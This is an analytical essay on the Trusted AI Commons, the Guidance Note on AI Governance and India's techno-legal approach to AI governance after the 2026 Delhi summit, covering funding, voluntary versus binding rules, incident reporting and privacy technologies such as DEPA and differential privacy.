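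Two meetings a year are enough to set priorities, but somebody else will have to act when a user reports a faulty tool. Two is also few for a field that changes this fast. Singh remarked that the picture of frontier risk had changed in the few months since the summit, and Ravindran corrected "months" to "weeks".

Digital Watch reports that speakers at a session on open-source evaluation stressed the need for volunteers to supply data and techniques and keep maintaining them. Their example was the Indic LM Arena, a community project that adapts an existing benchmark to Indian languages. In the original benchmark, people see two anonymous answers to the same question and vote for the better one, so the method is easy to adapt to a new language if enough of its speakers vote.

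Researchers have a reason to contribute, because more people will use and cite their work. The motives of companies and governments are less clear. Singh pointed out to Ravindran that safety research can reveal a company's vulnerabilities, and that countries may not want to pool their expertise with competitors.

### One tool, from submission to use

Suppose a university team in Nairobi builds a kit for testing medical chatbots in Swahili. It contains 400 questions with answers from local doctors, a program that scores the replies, and 60 attack prompts that have caused other chatbots to recommend dangerous doses. The team submits the kit to the Commons, keeps the files on its own server, and waits for the secretariat to list it.

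Someone should first check that the doctors' answers are right and that the program works. Neither CPPR nor Ravindran mentions a reviewer, a minimum standard or a procedure for removing a bad tool. Bad tools are a danger in catalogues of this kind. The World Privacy Forum, an American research group, reviewed 18 AI governance tools from governments and international bodies for *Risky Analysis* (2023) and found that more than 38% mentioned, recommended or used at least one of three methods it considered faulty. A listing in a government-backed repository also looks like a recommendation, so officials could end up trusting a tool that no one has tested.

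A health ministry in Tanzania then finds the kit and wants to try it on a chatbot that a company hopes to sell to the ministry. Some Kenyan phrases sound odd to Tanzanian patients, so the ministry first rewrites 50 questions. The kit's modular design is meant to allow such changes. CPPR gives a similar example, in which a country like Nigeria or Tanzania uses shared benchmarks to check whether an AI system for government procurement is fair, and calls it "a real capacity gain". That seems right, since many ministries would otherwise have no test at all. But the Tanzanian ministry has to judge for itself whether its edited version still measures the same thing as the original.

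A year later, doctors change the recommended treatment for malaria, and a dozen of the kit's answers are wrong. The questions have also been on the open internet, so developers may have trained newer chatbots on them, which would inflate the scores. The Nairobi team would have to correct the old answers and write new questions, but the student who built the kit may have graduated. CPPR and Ravindran don't describe expiry dates, a duty to maintain tools or payment for maintaining them. Because the repository is federated, the secretariat could flag or delist the kit but couldn't repair the team's copy.

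If a chatbot passes the kit's tests and later gives a child the wrong dose, the framework itself creates no liability, according to CPPR, and it doesn't require anyone to comply with anything. The drafters had a good reason for this, because few volunteers would share a tool if they could be sued over it. Open-source developers usually protect themselves in the same way. Inspect, for instance, has a standard licence that offers the software "as is", without any warranty. Whether the family can claim against the ministry or the chatbot's maker would depend on Tanzanian law.

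Another problem is that malicious users can download the attack prompts too. The risk is modest for prompts about medical doses, and the chatbot's maker can block them once it knows them. A kit that tests whether a model will help with cyberattacks or dangerous pathogens needs more care. Its developers could warn the model's maker before publishing it, or give it only to registered testers. Li, Pan and colleagues, who built the WMDP benchmark (2024) to measure knowledge relevant to biological, chemical and cyber weapons, removed sensitive material before releasing it. Neither CPPR nor Ravindran mentions such a rule for the Commons. Restricted access would also be hard to reconcile with the declaration, in which the participants describe resources "that all can access and adapt to their contexts".

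### Who endorsed it

CPPR reports that 22 countries and UNICEF had endorsed the Commons by February 2026. It names Brazil, Canada, France, Japan, Nigeria, Singapore and Britain among them. Some of the supporting countries have strong testing institutes of their own, while others would mainly borrow.

CPPR may have mistakenly applied the guidance note's count of 22 endorsing countries to the Commons. Kulkarni (2026), in *From Dialogue to Deployment*, an article in the Indian nationalist weekly *Organiser*, says 22 countries endorsed the note and gives no figure for the Commons. Singh and Ravindran also mention 22 countries only in connection with the note. But the same governments may well have endorsed both texts, since both came from the same working group.

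The United States endorsed the declaration, which mentions the Commons, but did not endorse the Commons itself. These positions are consistent, since a government can acknowledge a project without joining it. American companies and universities could still contribute tools on their own. The Commons probably loses American public money and any test methods that the US government's testing centre might have shared.

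In Tech Policy Press' *What the India AI Summit Leaders Declaration Means*, long-time contributors to the digital commons welcomed the declaration's general goals but complained that it makes no concrete commitments to open-source AI or the digital commons.

### The call for open-source tools

The most visible attempt to fill the repository was a call for open-source tools that the OECD and its partners issued at the summit on 17 February. The partners included the summit's organisers, Mozilla, Mistral AI, the British AI Security Institute and ROOST, a non-profit that builds open-source tools for online safety. The call covered tools for assessing, measuring and monitoring the safety, security and trustworthiness of AI, and its deadline was 31 March 2026.

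The OECD explained the call by comparing AI to the early days of personal computing, when, it argued, open-source antivirus software gave non-experts the confidence to use a computer for work and money. It said AI now needs something similar. The analogy also shows why upkeep matters, because antivirus software only protects people if somebody keeps adding new viruses to its list. Antivirus software also gives users a fairly simple answer, whereas a nurse who sees a score of 82% on a medical benchmark may still wonder about the other 18%.

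Developers had six weeks to respond, enough time to submit an existing tool but hardly enough to build a new one. In return, the partners offered a place in the OECD's online catalogue, publicity, and a chance to shape the Commons, but no grants or prize money. The OECD's page on the call does not list any selected tools or the number of submissions, so it is unclear how much the call produced.

### What exists, and who pays

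Ravindran gave the last detailed account of the repository's progress in June 2026, when he told Singh that the Commons had not received enough funding commitments to do development work. For the time being, it would collect other people's work and make it more visible. He said that his team had started gathering resources, that he understood India would host the repository, and that an announcement would come "soon". No launch had been reported by early December 2026. The repository may have opened without publicity, but there is no public list of its contents.

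The funding is also unclear. India presumably pays for the secretariat it hosts, but neither Ravindran nor CPPR names a funder or an amount.

The lack of development money matters because the missing tests are the expensive ones. Listing an existing benchmark costs almost nothing compared with building a new one. If three doctors each spent ten minutes checking every answer in a benchmark of 500 medical questions in one language, they would need 250 hours in total, before any software was written. Ten languages would take 2,500 hours, and some of the work would have to be repeated whenever medical advice changed.

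Ravindran plans to start with the cheap part, a repository of existing tools. He hopes that once people see it is useful, it will show where the gaps are, and funders can then direct research towards them. This order is sensible if money is short, but it depends on the early collection being good enough to attract users, and people working in the languages and settings with the fewest existing tools will find the least there. For the next summit, which Switzerland will host in 2027, he asked for a broader commitment of resources.

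### The OECD catalogue and MLCommons

The OECD already does much of what the Commons would do in its first phase. Its Catalogue of Tools and Metrics for Trustworthy AI lets developers share tools and users compare them. Users can also describe how a tool worked for them, and these descriptions are linked to the tool. The Commons could easily copy this modest form of quality control. For example, if the Tanzanian ministry reported that 50 of the kit's questions needed rewriting, the next ministry to use the kit would know to expect similar work.

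The Digital Public Goods Alliance's *DPGs for AI Collection* also gathers open-source tools for governments, civil society and international institutions, so another catalogue could simply give officials one more place to look.

Ravindran answers that the OECD works on a larger scale but without a particular focus on the Global South. A smaller collection, chosen for clinics with poor connections and languages with little data, would save officials a lot of searching. India and most other developing countries also don't belong to the OECD, and they may be more willing to contribute to a repository they help run. The OECD has agreed to highlight the Commons' resources in its own repositories, so the two needn't compete.

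MLCommons shows what the Commons might become with more money. Leading AI companies fund it, and Ravindran thinks its benchmarks and test suites could serve as industry standards. It is also working on tests for underrepresented languages. When Singh doubted that companies would share, Ravindran cited MLCommons as evidence that rivals already pay for common tests.

Paid upkeep allows MLCommons to keep part of the question set for AILuminate, its safety benchmark, secret so that developers can't train their models on it. An open repository can't do that unless somebody runs the secret part on users' behalf. MLCommons's funders include companies whose products it tests, which is an obvious weakness. Companies' willingness to pay for common benchmarks also doesn't show that they will reveal their own models' vulnerabilities, which was part of what Singh had asked about.

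| | Trusted AI Commons | OECD catalogue | MLCommons |
|---|---|---|---|
| Main work | Collecting existing tools, with a focus on the Global South | Listing tools and users' experience of them | Building and maintaining benchmarks |
| Who runs it | A secretariat in India, with a steering group | The OECD | An industry-backed organisation |
| Who pays | Not public; too little for development work | The OECD | Leading AI companies |
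| Status | Launch promised "soon" in June 2026 | In use | In use |

### "Repository diplomacy"

India has repeatedly proposed repositories in its foreign policy. In 2023, when it chaired the G20 group of large economies, it offered to host a global repository of digital public infrastructure, meaning shared systems such as digital identity and payments. At the United Nations, it has promoted a portal for countries to cooperate on cybersecurity. Arindrajit Basu (2026), in *What India’s Push for Global Digital Repositories Tells Us*, calls this "repository diplomacy" and considers the results so far fairly modest.

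His explanation starts from India's position between the powers. India is a large economy with serious problems in health, schooling and employment, and it needs technology and trade from partners who disagree with one another. A firm position on global AI governance would annoy one of them. It would also limit India's options at home, where ministries, companies and civil society still disagree about regulation. A repository gives India the standing of a leader of the Global South without requiring it to take a side.

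Basu accepts that such portals are useful to developing countries and come with no strings attached. He credits the cybersecurity portal with getting a UN forum on arms control to discuss practical help for poorer countries. But he worries that governments may treat a list of best practices as a substitute for transferring technology and paying for infrastructure. He also asks who decides what is "best". If a repository describes a project's benefits and leaves out its critics, other countries may copy systems that are inefficient or violate people's rights.

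However, Basu does not distinguish the Trusted AI Commons from the collection of use cases, and his objection about best practices fits the use cases much better. An entry about a successful welfare system advertises that system, while a bias test gives critics a way to show that the system unfairly rejects one group's claims. The objection still has some force against the tests, because whoever chooses them also chooses which failures people look for, and a government might prefer to leave out a test that embarrasses its own projects. But a repository of tests is much less likely to spread bad systems than a repository of success stories.

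India's motive is also a weak argument against the Commons. Diplomats may have chosen a repository because it offends nobody, but it could still help a nurse in Dar es Salaam. Tarunima Prabhakar, a speaker at the session that Digital Watch summarised, argued that where resources are short, organisations can avoid duplicating work by sharing their evaluation tools.

Some evidence suggests that India can run a growing repository. AIKosh, the IndiaAI Mission's domestic collection of datasets and models, opened in March 2025 with about 300 datasets. IMPRI's *Accessing AI Data* puts the total at 13,970 datasets and 329 models by August 2026, with about 56,000 downloads. That is roughly four downloads per item, so the collection has grown much faster than its use. AIKosh is also a national project backed by a government programme, and its success in India doesn't show that foreign universities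 and ministries would contribute to the Commons.

The reply is least convincing on funding. Basu warned in March that listing good practices is no substitute for funding their development, and Ravindran said in June that the Commons did not have that funding.

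## The guidance note and the case for voluntary measures

The working group's other output, the Guidance Note on AI Governance, is only a text, so it doesn't need a funder. Each government decides what to do about the issues the note lists. The description below is based on what Ravindran, the group's chair, said about the note rather than on its text, so it may be vaguer than the note or more favourable to it.

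### What the note covers

Ravindran told Singh that the note is neither a framework nor a policy, and that no government could adopt it as it stands. Instead of principles such as "AI should be accountable," the group wanted to write about specific issues that a policy has to settle, such as who investigates when a clinic's chatbot gives a child the wrong dose.

Some of the issues concern what Ravindran calls enablement, or giving people the means to build and use AI. He named capacity building, computing power and "similar concerns", which probably include data, given the shortage of datasets he had already described. India's domestic programme, the IndiaAI Mission, is an example of enablement. According to CPPR, it has provided more than 38,000 GPUs, the chips that train and run AI models.

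Ravindran thinks developing countries should be as concerned about enablement as about regulation. The two depend on each other, because a ministry that requires an audit of every medical chatbot needs people who can carry out audits. But enablement is much easier politically, because a new computing centre provokes less opposition than a rule with penalties. A government could work through the enablement half of the list and never get to regulation.

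On the regulatory side, Ravindran mentioned self-regulation, voluntary commitments and incident reporting. He said parts of India's system went into the group's note, but didn't specify which. India's guidelines include all three measures because the technology for automated compliance isn't ready. That is a good reason to want some other form of oversight, but not a reason to prefer self-regulation to ordinary law.

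The World Bank distinguishes four approaches to governing AI. In industry self-governance, companies write their own rules. Soft law consists of published norms without legal force. In a regulatory sandbox, a regulator lets companies try out products under supervision. Hard law is binding. The World Bank says self-governance directly affects companies' practices if they build it into their business models and culture. A company that has already sold its fever chatbot to a ministry may have little reason to do so.

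The note is soft law for governments, but a government could still respond to it with binding rules for companies. For example, a parliament could pass a statute with fines that covers one of the listed issues. The action plan in India's own guidelines includes "targeted legal amendments" as well as voluntary codes, according to BSA (2025), a software trade association.

Singh does not name the 22 countries that endorsed the note, about a quarter as many as endorsed the Delhi declaration. Other groups' papers received similar support. CPPR counts 24 countries behind the principles on reskilling, 22 behind a charter on access to AI resources, and 20 behind an alliance on inclusion. The note has attracted little attention. South Centre's *Leading Global AI Governance from Outcomes to Impact* (2026), a brief from an intergovernmental organisation of developing countries, goes through the declaration's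 outcomes one by one and does not mention the note.

### One issue, two sets of rules

Incident reporting means collecting reports of cases where an AI system caused harm, or nearly did, so that others can avoid repeating them. Suppose a chatbot that gives advice on fevers recommends an adult dose for a toddler in two countries that endorsed the note.

The first country runs a confidential database that companies and clinics may report to, and officials publish a summary each year. India plans a national incident database, which EY's article *AI governance guidelines* describes as improving safety without adding compliance burdens. The second country requires the company by law to notify a regulator within 15 days. The EU's AI Act sets a similar deadline for serious incidents with high-risk systems, but the EU has postponed those rules.

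| | First country | Second country |
|---|---|---|
| Who reports | Any company or clinic that chooses to | The company, by law |
| Deadline | None | 15 days |
| If the company stays silent | No consequence | The regulator can fine it |
| What the parents learn | Whatever the clinic tells them | The regulator's findings |

Both governments have followed the note. A third government that discussed incident reporting and decided against it could say the same.

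The first country's system may be no worse for learning from mistakes. Since 1976, American pilots and air traffic controllers have been able to report confidentially to a system run by NASA, and the aviation regulator generally waives penalties for unintentional violations that they report promptly. Pilots therefore have a reason to report near misses they might otherwise keep quiet about. But American operators must also report accidents by law, so the voluntary system supplements a compulsory one. The Global Network Initiative, an alliance of technology companies, civil society groups, investors and academics, has asked governments to set up incident databases as part of a broader call for accountability.

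### Amnesty International's criticism

Amnesty International's *AI Impact Summit failed to rein in destructive practices* (2026), a statement issued as the summit closed, criticises the whole series of summits and does not mention the note. Erika Guevara Rosas, a senior director at Amnesty, said the summits had advanced "soft governance instruments" while governments and industry deepened their alliances. She called on states to adopt "binding guardrails", including bans on technologies incompatible with human rights, and to give the public a real part in decisions.

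Amnesty cites an automated system in the Indian state of Telangana, which it says excluded thousands of people from help with food, income and housing. Al Jazeera reported in 2024 that one of them, a widow named Bismillah Bee, had lost her subsidised food because the system confused her late husband, a rickshaw puller, with a car owner who had a similar name. In 2022, India's Supreme Court ordered the state to recheck the ration cards it had cancelled, and officials then found thousands of families who were entitled to theirs.

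Lawyers call this kind of correction a remedy, a way for people to get a wrong decision reversed or receive compensation. JURIST's *India AI Impact Summit draws criticism* (2026), a legal news report on Amnesty's statement, says that voluntary pledges and industry standards are no substitute for enforceable regulation that gives people access to a remedy. In Telangana, a court used its power to order the recheck. A list of issues might have prompted officials to plan an appeals process before they switched the system on, but it couldn't have helped a family they ignored.

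Derechos Digitales (2026), a Latin American digital rights group, objected that the summit's results did not mention human rights. The declaration's text does not mention them. In July, however, an Indian minister told the UN dialogue on AI governance that the summit reflected principles that included upholding human rights, according to IANS's *India remains committed to shape safe AI future* (2026).

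### Countries differ

Ravindran argues for a voluntary text on the grounds that countries differ too much for a universal policy, that a prescriptive text would have lost nearly all its supporters, and that a shared list of issues is better than none.

Even the three countries that led the group take different approaches to AI safety. The Global Network Initiative's *Global Cooperation and Leadership on AI Safety* describes India as trying to build safety into the technical design of systems, while Brazil is drafting AI legislation. Japan passed an AI law in 2025 that contains no penalties.

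Many critics accept this premise. In October 2026, 80 organisations and experts endorsed an open letter on human rights in AI governance, which the Association for Progressive Communications' *MAP-AI Open Letter* summarises. They want countries to write their own rules, all based on international human rights law, rather than a comprehensive treaty or a single global regulator.

That basis is already binding on India, Brazil and Japan, which are all parties to the International Covenant on Civil and Political Rights and so must provide an effective remedy when someone's rights under it are violated. They accepted that obligation despite their differences. If countries agreed that anyone who loses welfare because of an algorithm can have a person review the decision, each could still choose its own courts and procedures. The premise therefore justifies leaving the details to governments, but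 not leaving out every firm minimum requirement.

Regulatory differences also have drawbacks. South Centre complains of "competing and sometimes contradictory regulatory approaches" that have sometimes pushed developing countries' priorities aside. Small countries probably lose most from this, because a large AI company can ignore one small market's rules more easily than a rule that twenty countries share.

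### The price of stricter wording

Ravindran told Singh that "almost none" of the note's supporters would have endorsed it if it had been prescriptive. He is well placed to judge, but he didn't say that the group had tried a stricter draft. The summits' record supports his view, since they "do not lead to binding agreements", according to *State of AI Governance 2025* (2026), a report from the Takshashila Institution, an Indian think tank. Brookings' *Sovereignty, safety, and scale* (2026) takes the American endorsement of the Delhi declaration as a sign that Washington may support voluntary cooperation while opposing formal global governance.

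But a text can be prescriptive without being binding. UNESCO's 2021 Recommendation on the Ethics of AI sets out what governments should do in eleven policy areas, and all 193 member states adopted it, though it has no legal force. Binding texts can also leave governments plenty of choice. The Council of Europe's 2024 treaty on AI requires its parties to make remedies available for human rights violations that result from AI systems, but lets them decide how. Japan, which co-chaired the working group, signed that treaty a year before the Delhi summit, as did Canada. Britain and the EU had signed earlier.

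These cases make "almost none" look too pessimistic, at least for detailed advice. Ravindran may well be right about binding duties in the Global South, since few developing countries have signed the Council of Europe's treaty. The group also used mild wording to win wide support but didn't get much, since roughly three quarters of the countries that endorsed the declaration did not endorse the note.

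Amnesty's objection applies even if the premise is true. Twenty-two endorsements help a family in Telangana only if at least one government acts differently because of them.

### Whether a list is better than none

Ravindran also said that a guiding document of this kind "has not really been produced before", which is an exaggeration. Besides UNESCO's text, there is a guide to AI governance and ethics from ASEAN (2024), the association of Southeast Asian states, with recommendations for governments. ASEAN expects some members to adopt only parts of it. The DCO, an intergovernmental body for the digital economy, has a manual to help its members turn ethical commitments into policies and laws. The OECD is developing an AI Policy Toolkit for countries beyond its usual membership, according to its *Summary statement of the GPAI Co-Chairs* (2026). *India Prepares for February 2026 AI Impact Summit*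 (Lele and Pradhan, 2026) cites a review that had collected 200 sets of AI guidelines and recommendations by 2023.

So an official in a country without an AI policy would already have had existing material to work from. The note may still be useful to that official, because a short list is quicker to read than a manual and this one drew on people who know what it is like to run a clinic with a poor connection. But the Atlantic Council, an American think tank, argues that "guidance is outpacing implementation", and the note adds to the guidance. Campaigners, think tanks and industry have all made this complaint. In June 2026 Nasscom, the Indian technology industry's association, joined the UN human rights office in calling for a move from principles to practice, as IANS's *Nasscom calls for practical implementation of AI governance* (2026) reports.

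A list could even be worse than none if a minister under pressure to pass a law cited the endorsement as a reason not to. *Reflections on AI governance from AI for Good Summit* (2025), by the think tank Research ICT Africa, recommends an approach that avoids this, in which governments start from companies' voluntary safety policies and turn them into enforceable rules for the whole industry, with independent national institutes to oversee them.

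Voluntary texts sometimes become law. The EU AI Act's definition of an AI system, for example, closely follows the one in the OECD's non-binding AI principles. This is the best argument for the note, but lawmakers could copy that definition into a statute, whereas the note is a list of issues and they would have to write the provisions themselves.

### What would settle it

The most direct evidence of the note's influence would be a new law or policy in which an endorsing country cites the note, or addresses one of its issues that earlier drafts had left out. India's guidelines don't count, because they came first and the note borrowed from them. Researchers would also need to compare endorsers with similar countries that didn't endorse, or they might credit the note with policies that countries would have adopted anyway.

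There is little sign of such use so far. In IANS's report of the July speech at the UN, the Indian minister cites India's national strategy and guidelines but not the note. India and Japan have since agreed a joint statement on AI. The governance section of the outline published by Japan's Ministry of Foreign Affairs mentions the G20, the OECD, the UN and the Hiroshima AI Process, which began in the G7, but not the note. As of early December 2026, no endorser appears to have announced a law or policy based on the note. Ten months is a short time for legislation, so this is still only weak evidence that the note won't be used this way.

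Even a dozen citations wouldn't show whether people are better protected, which is what Amnesty asks. That would take figures from countries that chose different rules: how many incidents companies report, how many people complain about an automated decision, and how many get it corrected. If voluntary databases stayed nearly empty while compulsory ones filled with useful reports, the critics would have the better case. Ravindran would have the better case if voluntary reports led to repairs while companies met a legal duty with uninformative paperwork.

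Somebody would have to collect these figures. UNESCO already assesses individual countries on AI ethics and governance. K4D's *Shaping the Future of AI* explains that UNESCO works with each country's government, which gives the assessors access but also the government a say in its own report. Ravindran mentioned no follow-up for the note. The organisers of the 2027 Geneva summit could begin by asking the 22 endorsers what they have changed since February 2026.

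## Techno-legal governance

Supporters of techno-legal governance would build legal duties into the design of a system, so that the software blocks a violation or at least records it. They want to depend less on people choosing to follow voluntary texts and on someone catching those who break ordinary laws.

The main official definition of techno-legal governance comes from the *India AI Governance Guidelines*, which Ravindran's committee drafted and India's IT ministry published in November 2025. The committee describes using technology "to embed legal requirements directly into system design", and sums this up as "digital architecture enforces what law requires".

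### What makes a control techno-legal

A lorry's speed limiter, for example, is a techno-legal control when the law determines its setting, the owner may not switch it off, and an inspector can see whether anyone has tampered with it. Under ordinary regulation, the police fine drivers after they break the speed limit. A technical standard describes how to build an accurate limiter, but nobody has to fit one unless a law or contract requires it. A haulier that fits limiters to save fuel has its own safeguard, which it can remove at any time.

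The same distinctions apply to AI. A company that stops its chatbot from discussing weapons is using its own safeguard. ISO/IEC 42001, an international standard for managing AI within an organisation, is one of the voluntary standards in Independent Directors Databank's (2026) summary of India's current rules. Either could become part of a techno-legal control, but only if it is tied to a legal duty.

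The idea is older than India's use of it. The American lawyer Lawrence Lessig argued in *Code and Other Laws of Cyberspace* (1999) that software design regulates behaviour much as law does, and European law has required "data protection by design" since 2018. India's version is distinctive because the government wants to offer the controls as public infrastructure, as it did with digital identity and payments, so that a small clinic, for example, could use them without paying to develop its own.

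Ravindran's committee recommended such controls where the regulatory aim is clear and many people would benefit, and noted that they work best when they have already been tested. Its examples were privacy tools, media authentication, and transparency in automated decisions that affect people's lives or livelihoods.

### The white paper

The Office of the Principal Scientific Adviser, which advises the Indian government on science, developed the idea in a white paper, *Strengthening AI Governance Through Techno-Legal Framework*. It released the paper on 23 January 2026, less than a month before the summit. New Kerala reports that Ravindran co-moderated a preparatory roundtable whose suggestions the office planned to include in the paper.

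According to DT Next's *Flagging governance risks*, the adviser's office starts by warning that existing law is mostly enforced after the fact. This is a good argument when the harm is permanent, since a fine cannot make a leaked HIV test result private again.

According to Vision IAS's summary, *White Paper on ‘Strengthening AI Governance Through Techno-Legal Framework’* (2026), the office proposes replacing what it calls "command-and-control" regulation with controls that designers build in from the start and adjust to the level of risk, with human oversight. The law firm AMLEGALS, in *Top 14 Insights from “Techno Legal Whitepaper on Strengthening AI Governance”*, names four pillars: standardised automated checks, audit trails, low-cost compliance through public infrastructure, and readiness for future technology. The controls would cover five stages of a system's life, beginning with data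 collection. AMLEGALS notes that the office's paper has no legal force, so it proposes tying duties to software without creating any.

### Four mechanisms

The table lists four mechanisms from these papers and the duty each would enforce. The duties come from India's Digital Personal Data Protection Act of 2023 and its rules.

| Mechanism | Legal duty | Technical control | Evidence it leaves |
|---|---|---|---|
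| Machine-readable consent | Use personal data only for the purpose the person agreed to | Software looks for a valid permission before it releases data | A record of the purpose, the data covered and the expiry date |
| Access logs | Protect personal data from misuse | The system links every request to an account | A list of who opened what, and when |
| Automated checks before release | Verify that software is unlikely to endanger people's rights (large or sensitive data users only) | The release system blocks a model that fails set tests | Test results for a specific version of the model |
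| Privacy-preserving computation | Keep personal data confidential | Training runs in a sealed environment and adds random noise | A record of which program ran and how much it could reveal |

Most of these duties are not yet in force. The ministry published the rules in November 2025, and organisations have until May 2027 to comply fully, according to Tech Jacks Solutions' *India's DPDPA and AI*. After that, the Data Protection Board can impose penalties of up to 2.5 billion rupees, about $30 million.

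The last row of the table combines several techniques. A confidential clean room is a sealed environment inside a computer, where even the machine's operators should be unable to read the data. Before sending the key to its records, a hospital receives an attestation, a cryptographic proof of which program is running inside. In federated learning, the records stay in each hospital and the model travels between them.

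Neither technique stops a finished model from revealing what it learned. The British government's Responsible Technology Adoption Unit, in *Data protection considerations for implementing federated learning* (2024), warns that personal information can still leak through a model's output. It suggests adding differential privacy, which has an exact definition. Take two sets of records, D and D′, that differ only in one patient's data. A training method M is differentially private if, for every set S of possible results,

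P(M(D) ∈ S) ≤ e^ε × P(M(D′) ∈ S) + δ

The number ε limits how much one patient's data can change the probability of any result, and δ is a tiny allowance for exceptions. Ignoring δ, one patient's data can raise a probability by at most about 11% if ε is 0.1, but can multiply it by as much as 7.4 if ε is 2. Engineers lower ε by limiting each record's influence on the model and adding random noise, which usually makes the model less accurate. Under the simplest accounting, the ε values of repeated training runs add up, so ten runs at ε = 0.2 use a total "privacy budget" of 2.

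### A hospital model, from consent to audit

India's best-developed scheme of this kind is DEPA, the Data Empowerment and Protection Architecture. It began in finance, where customers use digital consent records to share bank data with lenders. On 31 October 2026 the IT ministry launched a handbook for a newer version, DEPA for AI Training. According to *India's DEPA Framework* (Abrar, 2026), this version would let start-ups and researchers train models on data from hospitals, banks and public agencies.

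Suppose three hospitals want a start-up to train a model that outlines brain tumours on MRI scans. iSPIRT, a volunteer group that helped design DEPA, offers developers a similar demonstration in its *DEPA-Training*. The figures below are invented.

A patient agrees at admission to let the hospital use her scans for two years to train tumour models. The hospital stores her permission in a form that software can read. If another patient refuses, the software leaves his scans out of the training data.

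Requiring consent can distort the data, however. iSPIRT's *DEPA is India’s structural response to AI’s prevailing political economy* cites a Canadian stroke registry that needed each patient's consent. About 7% of the patients who consented died in hospital, compared with 22% of the others. A model trained only on the first group would have had too few examples of the worst strokes. iSPIRT concludes that consent can't be the only safeguard. The example supports this, though iSPIRT also has an interest in a scheme that gives developers more data. Ravindran's committee left open how far the law's research exception covers AI training without consent.

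Next, the hospitals and the start-up sign an electronic contract. It covers only the use of MRI scans to outline tumours, and sets an end date and a total privacy budget of ε = 2. The clean room checks these terms before it decrypts a scan, whereas the start-up could quietly break the same terms in a paper contract. Standard contracts could also save a lot of time. iSPIRT says 71 institutions in an earlier brain tumour project spent years negotiating individual agreements.

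The start-up then sends its training program to the clean room. The hospitals check the attestation and release their keys. The program trains the model and adds noise, without the start-up's engineers ever seeing a scan. Each run uses up 0.2 of the budget, so the clean room blocks any run after the tenth.

Before release, the software tests the model on 500 scans that the hospitals held back. The hospitals have agreed that the model must find at least 90% of tumours at each site. It finds 94% at the two city hospitals but only 81% at the third, which has an older scanner, so the release system blocks the model. People now have to decide whether to retrain the model or to release it for the city hospitals alone.

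A year later, an auditor can use the permissions, contract, attestations, spent budget and test results to establish that the approved program ran on permitted data. She can't tell from them whether patients understood what they had agreed to, or whether doctors now rely too much on the model. Ravindran's committee acknowledges that DEPA for AI Training has a "limited role" in governing what happens after training, and also recommends bias audits and rules for sensitive sectors.

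The patient may also withdraw her consent later. The hospital can exclude her scans from future training, but her data has already influenced the model. IndiaAI treats machine unlearning as an existing tool for such cases, and the adviser's office counts it among the technologies that could support the office's framework. iSPIRT calls it an unsolved problem unless developers retrain the whole model, which is probably the more accurate view for large models. Differential privacy reduces the problem by limiting what the model could have learned from any one patient, but it does not fulfil her request to withdraw.

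### Duties that resist translation into code

A rule such as "no access after 31 March" is easy to program, but "treat patients fairly" is much harder because somebody has to choose a numerical standard for fairness.

Suppose a model decides who gets an urgent scan. Among 100 men and 100 women, 20 men and 10 women are seriously ill, and a perfect model refers exactly those 30 people. An automated fairness check will block this model if the programmers define fairness as equal referral rates, but will pass it if they define fairness as finding the same share of ill people in each group. The choice between these definitions is legal and political, but it may look like a technical setting in an automated check.

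Fairness can also conflict with privacy. To find out whether a model works worse for one religious group, a hospital has to record patients' religion, but data minimisation requires it to collect as little data as possible. Independent Directors Databank lists this conflict among the white paper's trade-offs. Someone has to decide which to prioritise before software can enforce the decision.

Proportionality is even harder for a program to check. India's Supreme Court held in its 2017 *Puttaswamy* judgment that privacy is a fundamental right, and that the state may limit it only by law, for a legitimate aim and in proportion to that aim. If a health ministry wanted the records of every HIV patient to predict who will stop treatment, a program could check that the ministry requested only the approved fields, but not whether asking clinics to telephone patients would work as well with less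 intrusion.

Rigid controls also cause trouble in emergencies. If an unconscious patient arrives at night and the doctor on duty is not on the access list, the patient could die because the system blocks the doctor. Many hospitals therefore allow "break-the-glass" access, which lets the doctor override the block and records the override for later review. This makes improper access easier but leaves evidence of it, and it is often the better design where a duty has exceptions that nobody can list in advance.

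### Who answers when the control fails

Suppose a programming error switches off the noise, and an attacker extracts patients' details from the tumour model. The start-up wrote the program, a cloud company ran the clean room, and the hospitals relied on both. Under the data protection act, an organisation that decides why and how to process personal data is also responsible for its contractors, whatever their contracts say. The hospitals would therefore probably be responsible, perhaps together with the start-up. But any penalty would go to the government, so the patients would have to seek compensation elsewhere.

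For AI more generally, Ravindran's committee favours graded liability, which depends on what each party did, how much risk it could foresee and how careful it was. The committee has not worked out how to divide the blame in a case like this one. It also notes that a central bank committee recommended a "tolerant" attitude to one-off errors in finance. That may encourage companies to report errors, but it does little for people harmed by a company's first error.

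Good records would help a court, and AMLEGALS expects documentation to serve as evidence in disputes over liability. But records could also help a hospital that was at fault, which might argue that it took due care because the model passed every automated test, even if the tests were poor.

A control can fail even when it runs as designed, as the welfare system in Telangana shows. When the software confused Bismillah Bee's husband with another man, a log might have shown no malfunction. She needed an official who could check the facts and reverse the decision. The committee recommends complaint channels in several languages, which matter most where software enforces a rule automatically.

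### Results from 2025 and 2026

There is little evidence yet that India's controls work in practice. iSPIRT's designers report in *DEPA Private Inferencing* that financial firms ran more than two million customer queries through a related system within two weeks. The system can evidently handle that volume, but the figure doesn't show whether it prevented any misuse. No independent test of DEPA for AI Training appears to exist.

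Evidence on the underlying techniques is stronger but mixed. In September 2025 Google released VaultGemma, a one-billion-parameter language model trained from scratch with differential privacy (ε ≤ 2). Google found no detectable memorisation of the training text, so the protection seems to have worked. But the model performed only about as well as models trained without differential privacy roughly five years earlier. A hospital might accept that loss of performance for drafting letters but not for detecting tumours.

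In October 2025, researchers from Georgia Tech, Purdue University and the firm Synkhronix published TEE.fail, an attack on the kind of Intel and AMD hardware that clean rooms depend on. They attached a device costing less than $1,000 to a server's memory, extracted secret keys and forged attestations. The attack requires physical access to the server, and the manufacturers do not promise protection against that. The risk is modest in a well-guarded data centre, but the company that runs the centre has physical access, and clean rooms were supposed to spare hospitals from having to trust that company.

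Ravindran likewise told Singh that "the technology is not there yet", which is why India's guidelines also rely on incident reporting and voluntary commitments. Engineers may improve clean rooms and unlearning, but "yet" is too hopeful for fairness and proportionality, which somebody would still have to judge even with better software. Incident reports would remain useful there, since a doctor may notice a harmful pattern that automated checks weren't designed to detect.

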